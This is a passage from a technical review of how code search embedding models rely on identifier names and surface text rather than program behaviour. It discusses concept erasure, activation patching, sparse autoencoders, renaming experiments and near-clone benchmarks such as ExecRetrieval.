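where **d** is the difference between the two class averages, **μ** is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The factor Σ⁻¹ discounts whatever the other entries already account for. Take vectors of the form (a, a + z), where z is the property, a is unrelated information, and each is independently 1 or −1. The class averages differ only in the second entry. Plain projection sets that entry to zero and loses the copy of a stored there. LEACE turns the vector into (a, a), which removes z and keeps the copy.

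*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. In the table, the number before the slash is the word-prediction accuracy (%) after removing the property, and the number after the slash is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, accuracy was 94.1%.

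| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this replication, INLP failed the control twice because random removal did more damage. The newer methods pass every time, and their effects are far smaller. Removing dependency-label information with them lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with more than 80 with INLP, so most of the original drop probably came from removing other information as well.

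Both methods can also erase information that is only correlated with the class. If `divmod` is more common in one class, the class averages differ in the entries that record it, so the methods will erase part of that record. SPLINCE, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), adds a constraint that preserves the vectors' covariance with a second label. Using the presence of `divmod` as that label would protect the record of it, but this only works for correlates that researchers have thought of.

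Erasure can also remove too little. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may still recover a property that linear ones no longer can. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for pairwise ranking when the class averages are equal, which affects search directly. Suppose ten snippets of one kind all score 0, while nine of another kind score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both averages are 0, yet the second kind wins 90% of comparisons. Anyone who erases a property should therefore check whether the ranking can still separate the classes, as well as whether a new probe can.

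*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines the two kinds of failure in one score, the harmonic mean of how completely an intervention removes its target property and how well it preserves other properties. An intervention that scores 0.9 on removal and 0.3 on preservation gets 0.45.

### Erasing the programming language from code embeddings

In *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023) erased information about programming language from the embeddings of models used for code search. Before the erasure, a linear probe could easily read a snippet's language from the embeddings of all five models they tested. Their simplest method subtracts each language's average embedding from the embedding of every snippet in that language. Another method, CS-LRD, finds a small set of directions along which the languages' averages differ and projects them out of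 the embeddings.

The effect is clearest when the query is a program and the task is to find its translation. CodeT5+, a model trained partly to match text with code, had an average MRR of 0.895 when the collection contained only the target language. When the collection also contained other languages, including the query's own, the MRR fell to 0.299, largely because the model preferred snippets in the same language to translations of the query. Projecting out nine directions raised it to 0.417. Accidentally removing other useful information would be unlikely to raise the MRR, so this is good evidence that the ranking was using the programming language.

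For English queries, the effect of removing the language component from the vectors depends on how the model was trained. UniXcoder's MRR on CodeSearchNet rose from 0.365 to 0.395 when the collection mixed six languages, and from 0.466 to 0.497 when it contained one. Language differences between snippets can't explain the second gain, since all the snippets were in the same language. The gain appeared only when Utpala and colleagues also removed the English component from the queries. Subtracting the average English vector from a query lowers each snippet's score by its similarity to English text in general, which penalises snippets that score well whatever the query is. CodeT5+ did not improve, and the other models did not improve significantly after contrastive training on matched pairs. Search training seems to remove most of this dependence without the subtraction.

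### Copying activations from one run to another

Erasure acts on a finished embedding, while activation patching is used to find the part of the network that produces an effect. Researchers run the model on two nearly identical inputs and copy one internal value from the first run into the second. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) uses this method to study how TAS-B, a text retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads, responds to repeated query words.

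For the query "average snowfall nyc", they added "snowfall" to the end of a document. They added a filler word, "a", to a second copy so that both had the same length. The first copy normally scores higher. They then ran the model on the filler copy, replaced the output of one component with its output from the "snowfall" run, and measured how much of the difference returned:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{snowfall}}-s_{\text{filler}}}$$

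If the filler copy scores 0.60, the "snowfall" copy 0.70 and the patched run 0.68, the recovery is 0.8. Repeating this for each component shows which ones account for the difference in score.

Patching just four of the 72 heads recovered the whole difference. Switching these heads off, or fixing them at their average output, made the model perform significantly worse. The two in the earliest layers mostly attended from the added word to its other occurrences in the document. TAS-B encodes documents without seeing the query, so these heads cannot be comparing the document with the query. They respond to repetition within the document, which raises the final score if the repeated word is also in the query.

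The finding is narrow. Chen and colleagues chose the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most. The four heads had a strong effect on the most relevant tenth of documents and almost none on the least relevant tenth. When the researchers deleted query words instead of adding them, no individual head mattered much. Still, the finding is direct evidence that part of a neural retriever's score comes from counting words, which attention maps alone could not establish.

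A similar experiment on code could use snippet A and a copy with 60 changed to 100. If the model ranks A higher, patching could locate where the constant affects the score. If both get the same score, the model has already failed the test, and there is no difference for patching to recover.

Patching also works on part of a vector. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* examines how a language model judges whether code is correct. It swaps only the component in a chosen subspace and counts how often the model gives the predicted verdict. The same swap on finished embeddings is a stricter test than erasure, because it tests a prediction about which way the ranking should move. In Model X above, replacing snippet A's first entry with snippet B's lowers A's cosine from 0.89 to 0.27, below B's 0.44. In Model Y, A's cosine falls only to 0.92, and A stays first.

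### Changing what the program means

A capable probe might also work out a program's behaviour itself, from vectors that store only the text. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested this by keeping the model's vectors unchanged and changing the meaning of the programming language.

Researchers trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. In the training text, each program followed five examples of the grid before and after it ran. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples. The researchers then used probes to try to read the robot's position, its heading and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's hidden states, partway through each program. The training text never showed these intermediate positions.

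Next, Jin and Rinard re-ran the same programs under altered rules. In the "flip" version, "turn left" meant "turn right" and vice versa. In the "adversarial" version, every command had another command's effect. They trained new probes to predict the new positions from the old hidden states. If those states held only a list of commands, a probe should learn one set of meanings as easily as another.

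| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best on the original meanings, so the hidden states contain some information about what the commands really do. But the strongest probe also recovered most of the altered behaviour, so it must have computed much of it itself. The model's prompt also included the programs' real results, which help a probe with the original meanings but not with the altered ones, so they may account for some of the gap.

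As a control, a probe could be trained to predict the outputs of each function when run in an interpreter that exchanges `+` and `-`. This suits code better than using random labels, because the altered outputs still follow from the program's text. If probes predict the real outputs no better than the altered ones, their accuracy is not evidence that the embeddings represent behaviour.

### Breaking embeddings into sparse features

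The methods so far test a property that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without being told what they are. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf v\approx\mathbf b+\sum_j h_j\,\mathbf w_j$$

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **w**ⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, and almost all of the strengths *h*ⱼ are zero for any one text. Feature *j* adds *h*ⱼ(**q** · **w**ⱼ) to a snippet's dot product with the query. Researchers usually name a feature by having a language model describe the texts that activate it most. A literature search found no study that applied this method to a code search model, so the examples come from text.

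The first check is whether the features contain the information the ranking depends on. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) replaces a text retriever's embeddings with versions rebuilt from the features and measures how much retrieval performance remains. Without this check, the features could look sensible but omit whatever determined the results. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains its autoencoder for medical retrieval as well as reconstruction. This may make the features more useful, but some may then reflect the autoencoder's training more than the original retriever.

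For each query and document, *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the features active in both by erasing their directions from the document's embedding. Similarity fell on all seven datasets. Erasing features active only in the document raised it on average. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction present in both texts usually adds to their dot product, so removing it should lower the score whatever the feature's description says.

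Their second test measured retrieval. They used 30% of the queries to find features that relevant pairs share more often than irrelevant ones, then weakened or strengthened those features for the other 70%. Weakening them made retrieval worse on most datasets, while strengthening them preserved or improved it. Strengthening an equal number of other features made retrieval worse. Short posts from Twitter were the one exception. These results show that the chosen features matter for ranking on new queries, at least when the system ranks by rebuilt embeddings.

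*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) broke each token's final vector into features, treated the features as words, and ranked documents with BM25 instead of cosine similarity. On LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the limits of single-vector search, the retriever Contriever put 2.1% of the relevant documents in its first ten results. BM25 found 41.4% using Contriever's features and 94.4% using the original words. So Contriever's token vectors contained much information that its ranking did not use. Some of it may have been lost when the model averaged the token vectors into one embedding.

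A language model classified the features of one retriever, and about a third were purely lexical, meaning they responded to a particular word in any context. Most of the rest marked broad topics, and only about a tenth marked a specific idea expressed in different words. In a code search model, the most informative feature would be active for snippets A and C but not for B. If suppressing it made C rank below B for the query "convert seconds to time", the ranking would depend on something that the two correct functions share and that could not come from their names.

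## Removing names and comments from the code

Removing names from the code and searching again is a simpler way to find out how much a ranking depends on them, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Snippet C is snippet A after this edit.

### How to run the test

Start by deleting comments and docstrings. In a benchmark built from docstrings, any that stay in the code are copies of the queries.

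The next step is to use a parser to find every name the snippet itself defines and replace each one throughout its scope. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the replacement consistent and one-to-one, so two variables never get the same name. Names defined elsewhere, such as `divmod`, have to stay, because a substitute would be undefined in Python.

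The next step is to run both versions on the same inputs to check that they do the same thing. In Python, the call `seconds_to_time(seconds=3725)` fails if the renaming changes the parameter in the function but not in the call. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) also compared the syntax trees of the two versions to confirm that only the names had changed.

The last step is to embed the altered snippets with the same model, repeat every query, and compare each correct answer's rank before and after. Individual ranks show differences that an average can hide. MRR falls from 1 to about 0.5 if every correct answer slips from first place to second, but also if half stay first and the rest fall far down the ranking. In the second case, the model relies on names far more for some functions than for others, and reading those functions can help explain why.

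The choice of new names matters too:

| New names | First line of snippet A | What the names still convey |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | `def seconds_to_time(seconds):` | What the function is for |
| Neutral | `def func_0(var_0):` | Which names are functions and which are variables |
| Random | `def qzkvt(hwopx):` | Nothing |
| Borrowed from other code | `def resize_image(width):` | Something false |

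*Deep Code Search with Naming-Agnostic Contrastive Multi-View Learning* (2024) uses borrowed names, swapping each variable name in CoSQA for another from the same dataset.

The experimenter must also decide whether to rename the whole pool or only the correct answer. In the earlier example, leaving out memorisation, a snippet scores 0.2 for answering the query and 0.5 for matching its words. Snippet A does both and scores 0.7, while the inverse function B only matches the words and scores 0.5. If both are renamed, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0, so A stays first. If only A is renamed, it scores 0.2 and B ranks first with 0.5. Renaming the whole pool therefore tests whether the model can pick out the right function without names, and renaming only the answer tests whether the remaining evidence for it can outweigh the names on wrong functions.

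The second situation also arises in ordinary code. *OASIS* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CodeSearchNet in which the query is "Get a parameter from a layer in the network". The correct function is called `find`, while two wrong ones, `getParameter` and `get_layer_output`, share more words with the query.

### AdvTest, the early version

*CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, includes AdvTest, a version of CodeSearchNet's Python test set with every function renamed `func` and the variables renamed `arg0`, `arg1` and so on. In a trial of the renaming, CodeBERT's MRR (out of 100 here and below) fell from 86.9 to 50.7. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ordinary text, fell from 80.9 to 41.9.

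The two models scored only 27.19 and 18.33 on the finished AdvTest. Names can't account for that further drop, because each query now searched all 19,210 test functions instead of the 1,000 candidates used in earlier tests. CodeBERT scored 86.9 on CodeSearchNet and 27.19 on AdvTest, and attributing the whole difference to names overstates their effect by more than half.

Newer models do much better on AdvTest. Without training on CodeSearchNet, Gao and colleagues' model, also named OASIS, scored 57.27, CodeSage-large 52.67 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 46.84. The last two scored almost the same on CodeSearchNet's ordinary Python test (70.77 and 70.84), so AdvTest can reveal differences that the ordinary test does not.

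*One Model, Many Skills* (2026) uses AdvTest on the grounds that it forces models "to rely on semantics rather than lexical overlap". CodeXGLUE's example counts against this. The query is "Scans through a string for substrings matched some patterns". The function `matchall` has been renamed `func`, but its body still calls `re.findall`. A model could connect that library name with the query and ignore the rest of the function.

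*GenCodeSearchNet* (2023) describes AdvTest more modestly, as a test of robustness to covariate shift, meaning test inputs that look different from the training inputs. That description fits because the functions in AdvTest's training set keep their names, so training on them doesn't expose a model to code full of `arg0` and `arg1`.

### SACL and the step-by-step removal of text

*SACL* (Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie, 2025) removed docstrings and names in stages from solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, two public sets of short Python problems. The table gives the HumanEval results for GIST-large, an embedding model, with Recall@1 measured on a fully altered pool.

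| Removed | Recall@1 (%) | Average rank, whole pool altered | Average rank, only the answer altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | 98.8 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Docstrings, variable names | – | 1.35 | 5.18 |
| Docstrings, function names | 54.3 | 8.05 | 20.29 |
| Docstrings, all names | 18.9 | 87.18 | 288.27 |

Removing both variable and function names hurts search performance far more than removing either kind alone, because a model can partly make up for the loss of one by using the other. A study that renames only variables will therefore underestimate how much a model depends on names. Which kind matters more varies. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, removing variable names was slightly worse than removing function names (average ranks of 2.23 and 1.74 in a fully altered pool).

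The average rank of 87 with all names removed doesn't describe a typical query. The correct answer was still in the first ten for 42.7% of queries, so its rank for the others must have averaged about 150. If the pool was like the one in *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024), which combines HumanEval and MBPP into about 1,100 documents, random ordering would give an average rank of about 550, so even 288 is much better than guessing.

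When Gupta and colleagues altered only the correct answer, its average rank got more than three times worse than when they altered the whole pool. They conclude that retrievers favour well-documented code even when it is irrelevant. The correct function contains the same information in both cases, so the extra drop in rank must come from how the model scores the other functions.

But HumanEval exaggerates the effect of renaming. Its queries include the function's signature, the line with its name and parameters, so before the renaming each query contained an exact copy of a line in the correct answer. Few people searching for code could type that line. On MBPP, whose queries share fewer words with the code, removing only the docstrings cut GIST-large's Recall@1 from 98.6 to 62.4. Removing the names as well cut it to 9.0, which is still a steep drop but from a much lower starting point than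 on HumanEval.

One of SACL's worked examples shows why someone should read the altered code. The correct snippet's parameter had become `var_0`, but the wrong snippet that outranked it still had parameters called `value`, `list_num` and `index`.

### CLARC and the difference between models

CLARC, a C and C++ benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 1,245 test pairs from 45 GitHub projects. All its functions compile. Language models wrote the queries, and people checked samples against descriptions by expert programmers. The benchmark separates 526 self-contained functions, which use only the standard library, from 469 that use types defined elsewhere in the project and 250 that call the project's own helper functions. In one version the names are neutral, such as `func_a` and `class_d`, and in another they are random strings.

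These are the MRR scores for two commercial models, with the whole pool renamed:

| Model | Functions | Original | Neutral | Random | Loss, original to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | Self-contained | 86.93 | 84.22 | 80.68 | 7% |
| Voyage-code-3 | Custom types | 92.10 | 77.18 | 69.43 | 25% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Self-contained | 80.16 | 70.13 | 60.75 | 24% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Custom types | 81.66 | 37.14 | 27.55 | 66% |

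With every name replaced by a random string, Voyage-code-3 still put the right self-contained function first 73% of the time, down from 81% (first row). OpenAI's model lost two thirds of its score in the last row. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models rely heavily on lexical features rather than on the semantics of code, which describes the first row poorly but fits the last row much better.

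The queries make both rows harder to interpret. One query describes a function that takes a `char`, checks whether it lies between '0' and '9', and returns a `bool`. The types and character literals survive renaming, so a model can match them without following the logic. Voyage-code-3's small loss on self-contained functions therefore doesn't prove that it represents behaviour.

The opposite happens with custom types. These queries were written under instructions to include the input and output types, so one query mentions a structure called `OptAnc` with fields called "left" and "right". Renaming removes `OptAnc` from the code but leaves it in the query, where it no longer helps the model find the code. Some of the loss in this group therefore comes from breaking a match that the benchmark's instructions created.

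But both models searched the same altered code with the same queries. Unless Voyage-code-3 had memorised these projects, its score of 69.43 shows that the altered code still held a good deal of usable information, and that OpenAI's model made little use of it. Comparing models on the same renamed pool is therefore more informative than either model's drop in score alone.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far renaming moved each embedding. The shift was larger when names made up more of the snippet's text, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.76, and had little relation to the code's length or complexity. So the embeddings encode names, though this doesn't show how much names affect the ranking.

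They also compiled the functions to x86 assembly and to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run. On self-contained functions, Voyage-code-3 fell to 29.02 for assembly and 27.19 for WebAssembly, and OpenAI's model fell to 8.61 and 6.60. Compilation removes the names, but it also makes the average self-contained function about six times longer and replaces its loops and conditions with machine instructions, so these scores reflect the unfamiliar languages more than the missing names.

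### Lost information

A correct function can also drop in the ranking because its names held information that the rest of the code lacks, as with seconds and arcseconds. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise code before and after renaming. GPT-4o recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper, but without the names it could only describe updates to a grid. On a set of such classes, its summary score fell from 87.3 to 58.7. On programming contest solutions, where variables tend to have names like `n` anyway, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

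*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites evidence that renaming identifiers also significantly reduces human readers' performance. A search model that can't find an anonymised Minesweeper class may be doing no worse than a programmer would.

The second half of the SACL paper tests how far this explanation goes. Gupta and colleagues gave the altered code to a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had it write a short description of each function. They then ranked by a weighted average:

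$$\text{score}=0.3\times\text{similarity to code}+0.7\times\text{similarity to description}$$

With all names removed, Recall@1 rose from 18.9 to 31.7 on HumanEval and from 9.0 to 18.4 on MBPP. In one example, the query was for a string of space-separated integers. The correct function had a similarity of 0.49 to the query, lower than the 0.54 for a function that checks whether a sequence is linear. The two functions' descriptions scored 0.73 and 0.56 respectively. This gave final scores of 0.65 and 0.55 and moved the correct function from 18th place to first.

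Llama wrote the descriptions from the anonymised code, so the code must still have contained the necessary information, which GIST-large had failed to use. The descriptions did not make GIST-large better at reading code, since it only had to match English with English. However, HumanEval and MBPP are so widely known that Llama may have recognised some solutions rather than worked out what they do. Even with the descriptions, about two thirds of the HumanEval answers were not ranked first, so lost information could still explain many of those failures.

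### Unfamiliar input

Models rarely see code in which every name is a random string, and they may handle it badly for that reason alone. Le and colleagues found signs of this when they tested models on predicting a program's output. Names can't affect the output, so renaming removes no relevant information. On contest solutions, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 65.3% with placeholders such as `var1`, and to 56.4% with names made of easily confused characters. Neither kind of name indicates what the program does, so the nine-point difference in accuracy must come largely from the form of the names.

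If unfamiliarity is the problem, practice should help. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+ on 5,472 pairs from other projects, using a different set of names each time. These are its scores on self-contained functions:

| Names in the training code | Original | Neutral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.84 | 40.18 | 29.52 |
| Original | 76.51 | 70.19 | 50.71 |
| Neutral | 74.49 | 72.69 | 52.34 |
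| Random | 75.89 | 70.02 | 60.93 |

Most of the improvement on random names came from general training in C and C++ search. Training on code with its original names added 21 points, and training on random names instead added another 10. After training on neutral names, CodeT5+ scored less than two points lower on neutral code than on the original code.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gaps persist whatever the training data. This holds for functions with custom types, where the same training left a gap of 22 points, but queries for those functions can contain type names that are missing from the code. The results for their other fine-tuned model, OASIS, are hard to interpret because the training itself seems to have damaged the model. Even training with the original names lowered its score on ordinary code with custom types from 88.30 to 78.26.

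He et al. tried a similar remedy on a task where the query is itself a program and the model must find others that solve the same problem, so lost intent matters less. They rewrote programs by renaming variables and changing loops and conditions, then trained models to give each program and its rewritten versions similar embeddings. On rewritten test programs, performance rose by a median of 8.1 percentage points, recovering some but not most of the loss. Because they combined the rewrites, the result doesn't show how much of the remaining loss came from names.

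### Misleading names

Shen and colleagues' September 2026 study avoids both explanations by replacing names with false ones. Their code search test used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet and gave each either placeholders or names from a randomly chosen function.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.05 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
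| OpenAI text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 72.15 | 47.21 |

The further drop of 25 to 36 points is hard to explain by lost information or strange-looking text, because both changes remove the original names and the borrowed names are ordinary words. More likely, the models gave the false names more weight than the code that contradicted them. We can't confirm this from MRR, which doesn't show whether a function moved towards queries that fit its borrowed names.

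To check the direction of the effect, Shen and colleagues asked language models that generate text to choose between two descriptions of a function, the correct one and that of the function whose names had been borrowed. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.98% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with borrowed names. The code therefore contained enough information to choose correctly without the original names, and the borrowed names misled the model.

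In another test, names made little difference. Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable when the surrounding code already determined it, and changed only that variable's name. Across 317 variables, accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Language models can evidently ignore a name when nearby code gives the answer. Neither experiment included a code search model.

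Names can also trigger memorised answers. Le and colleagues changed the inputs to contest programs and counted how often a model still gave the output for the old input. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output nine times with the original names, five times with confusable names and three times with misleading ones. The counts are small, but they mean that a lower score after renaming could come from weaker recall of memorised examples as well as from the loss of matching words.

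### A control that would settle it

None of these studies included the most important control, which is to test the search model only on queries that a person can answer from the anonymised code. Researchers would show programmers each query with the renamed correct function and the model's highest-ranked wrong ones, and keep only the queries for which the programmers chose correctly. Any remaining drop in performance could not be due to information lost with the names.

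Names replaced in the code should also be replaced in the queries. If `OptAnc` becomes `class_d` in the code, a query that mentions `OptAnc` should use `class_d` too. Shen and colleagues did this for function names, which appeared in only 2 of their 600 descriptions.

To deal with the model's unfamiliarity with renamed code, the experimenter could fine-tune two copies of it on the same functions for the same number of steps, keeping the original names for one copy and using common but uninformative names, such as `data` and `result`, for the other. The experimenter would then run the selected queries through the second copy three times: with the original names, with uninformative names throughout the pool, and with borrowed names on the correct answers only.

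If that copy did much worse with uninformative names, it would be failing to use information that programmers had found in the code. If it still did well with uninformative names but failed with borrowed ones, it could use the code but gave more weight to the names. If it still did well with both, names would not be determining its rankings, but it might be matching `divmod` and `3600` with the idea of time. Only an edit that changes the function's behaviour and keeps those words could rule that out.

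## Keeping the words and changing what the code does

The opposite test to anonymisation keeps a snippet's words and changes its behaviour. The experimenter adds a near-clone of the correct function to the pool, with a small edit that makes it wrong, and checks which of the two the model ranks higher. Both have the same name and almost the same text, so matching words does little to separate them.

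### One function and its wrong copies

ExecRetrieval, which Kapoor released in September 2026, applies this test to 939 Python tasks. One query asks for the smallest power of two that is at least as large as a given positive integer. Here are the correct function, filled in from the paper's excerpt, and one of its near-clones:

```python
# Correct
def next_power_of_two_bitwise(n):
    if n < 2:
        return 1
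    n -= 1
    shift = 1
    while (n >> shift) > 0:
        n |= n >> shift
        shift <<= 1
    return n + 1

# Near-clone
def next_power_of_two_bitwise(n):
    if n < 2:
        return 1
    n -= 2
    shift = 1
    while (n >> shift) > 0:
        n |= n >> shift
        shift <<= 1
    return n + 1
```

The correct version subtracts 1, sets every bit below the highest one, and adds 1. For 5, it gets 4 (100 in binary), sets the lower bits to make 7 (111), and returns 8. The near-clone, which differs by one character, gets 3 (11) and returns 4, even though 4 is smaller than 5.

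The benchmark contains three more near-clones of this function:

| Edit | Example of a wrong result | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `n -= 1` becomes `n -= 2` | 5 gives 4, not 8 | One more than a power of two |
| `n < 2` becomes `n <= 2` | 2 gives 1, not 2 | Only 2 |
| `n + 1` becomes `n - 1` | 5 gives 6, not 8 | Everything from 2 up |
| The check `if n < 2` disappears | 0 gives 0, not 1 | Only 0 and negative numbers |

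Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the tasks. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct function, seven to ten tests, and four copies of the function with one edit each. An edit could change a constant, operator, comparison or boundary, swap two arguments, or remove a check for a special case. Half of the edits change a single character.

Kapoor ran all the code and kept a task only if the correct function passed every test and each near-clone failed at least one. Running the code was essential because, in an earlier attempt that also allowed freer rewrites, 127 of 400 functions that were supposed to be wrong passed all their tests. The final pool has 939 correct functions and 3,755 near-clones, four for every task but one.

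### The correct function is found but not first

Kapoor tested 23 configurations of embedding models, plus BM25. The best of them, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, put the correct function in the first ten results for every query, but ranked it first for only 33.1% of queries (95% confidence interval 29.9% to 36.2%). In 624 of the 628 cases where it didn't rank the correct function first, the top result was one of the query's own near-clones.

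Removing near-clones from the pool shows how much they matter. These are the Hit@1 scores (%) for two of the models, averaged over every choice of which near-clones to keep:

| Near-clones per query | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 40.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6 | 61.3 | 40.9 | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| Random order | 100 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 20 |

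Both models look almost perfect when tested without near-clones. Most code search benchmarks have no deliberate near-clones, so a model could score 99.3% on one of them and still score 33.1% here.

The last row shows the chance level for a model that recognises the topic but can't detect the error. For such a model, the correct function and its *d* near-clones fill the top places in random order, so the correct one ranks first with probability 1/(*d* + 1). With four near-clones, Gemini Embedding 2 is 13 points above that level. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is 1.4 points above it, which is within sampling error for 939 queries.

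The Qwen model does clearly better than chance with one near-clone in the pool, scoring 61.3% against 50%. With all four near-clones in the pool, it put the correct function in the first three places 78.4% of the time, where random order would give 60%. So it usually ranks the correct function above some of the near-clones, but seldom above all four.

The 20% baseline also may not hold, because it treats the five functions as interchangeable when the four near-clones are all edits of the correct one. If each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, the correct function ranks first only when all four edits lower the score. The probability of that is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If the four edits always moved the score in the same direction, the probability would be 50%.

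Over all 23 embedding configurations, the correct function outscored a given near-clone in 55.7% of comparisons. So although 19 of the 24 systems scored below 20%, these low scores don't mean that embedding models rank wrong code above correct code on average.

The comparison with one near-clone is easier to interpret because its chance level is 50% however the edits are related. Gemini Embedding 2 scores 67.8%, which is what a model would score if it recognised the correct function in about 36% of pairs and guessed in the rest. The equivalent for Qwen3-Embedding-8B is about 23%. Both models' rankings are therefore weakly sensitive to the edits, Gemini's more than Qwen's.

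### Is it sensitivity to behaviour?

Even this weak preference for correct code might have nothing to do with what the code does. Programmers write `n -= 1` far more often than `n -= 2`, so a model could prefer the correct function because it looks more typical. It might also have seen the correct version of a common function in training.

One way to check is to add harmless edits of the same size, which ExecRetrieval doesn't include. If `n` is an integer, changing `n < 2` to `n <= 1` doesn't affect what the code does, while changing `n < 2` to `n <= 2` introduces an error. If both edits lower the score equally, the model is reacting to the change in the text and not to its effect.

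Two more of Kapoor's tests suggest that the models are not sensitive to what code does. In the first, near-clones scored at least as high as the correct function in 43.4% of comparisons when the edit spanned one character, and in 39.5% when it spanned more than 20. The small size of some edits therefore does not fully explain the models' failures.

The second test put several errors into the same copy, using four of the smaller models and 371 queries. Copies with one error scored at least as high as the correct function 49.0% of the time, and copies with four errors did so 47.6% of the time. A copy with four errors will usually be wrong on more inputs, so a model that represented behaviour even roughly should have been better at rejecting it.

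These results concern only the ranking, so a probe might still detect the errors in the embeddings.

### When the query does not settle the answer

The last near-clone in the table of edits omits the check but is still correct for every positive integer, which is all the query covers. ExecRetrieval counts it as wrong because one of the tests calls the function with 0. A model that scored it as highly as the original would not be making a mistake. Kapoor acknowledges that the tests may go beyond what a query specifies.

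Unspecified edge cases probably don't explain most of the failures. If they did, copies with a missing check should have had one of the highest failure rates. But the models failed on these copies least often, in 39.3% of comparisons, against 42.8% to 48.0% for the other five kinds of edit. Copies with a missing check also make up only 329 of the 3,755 near-clones. However, other edits, such as changing a boundary, can also affect only inputs that the query doesn't cover.

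The remedy is the same as for anonymised code: keep only the pairs that programmers can decide, here without seeing the tests.

### Errors that people made

A model might do better on mistakes that programmers actually make. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 retrievers on existing collections of good and bad code. Its main measure is the share of pairs in which the better snippet scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. Two collections concern correctness. One has accepted and rejected submissions to 348 programming contest problems, and the other has 467 real bugs from Java projects, each with its fix.

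| Retriever | Contest submissions (%) | Java bugs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 52.2 | 62.6 |
| RepLLaMA-8B | 48.6 | 65.5 |
| BM25 | 46.1 | 64.9 |

The Java results are similar to Gemini Embedding 2's 67.8%, but BM25, which only counts words, does nearly as well. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries by summarising the fixed code, so they tend to share words with it. For example, one query describes a method that copies a line and "negates" its direction. The fixed version calls `negate()`, while the buggy one calls `subtract`. Voyage-code-3's three-point lead over BM25 is therefore a better guide to what it adds than its 18-point lead over guessing.

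The contest queries avoid this problem because they are the original problem statements. On those, 19 of the 23 retrievers scored below 50%. (In the published table, two pairs of models have identical scores on six of the seven datasets, probably because of copying errors, but the four models above aren't among them.) The correct and wrong programs also differ in ways other than correctness. Geng and colleagues chose the fastest accepted submissions as the correct programs, and some of the wrong programs don't compile. A model that scores near 50% could therefore still be somewhat sensitive to correctness, and Voyage-code-3's 59.6% could partly come from style.

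Natural bugs make the test more realistic, but they also make a success harder to explain than a one-character edit does.

### Leaving the decision to a later stage

Many search systems use embeddings only to collect candidates, and a slower step then chooses among them. Representing the topic may be enough for collecting candidates, and the relevant result is Gemini Embedding 2's perfect score for the first ten results. Some insensitivity to changes in code may even be useful. Sun and colleagues found that models which are good at matching programs by function tend to produce embeddings that change less when code is rewritten, and a model that is insensitive to most rewrites may also be insensitive to small errors.

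This is a good argument for using such models, even though they find code on the right topic without reliably distinguishing working code from broken code. That limitation matters more in collections with many near-clones, but nobody has measured how common these are. They could be common where a coding agent stores its failed attempts or an index includes old versions of files.

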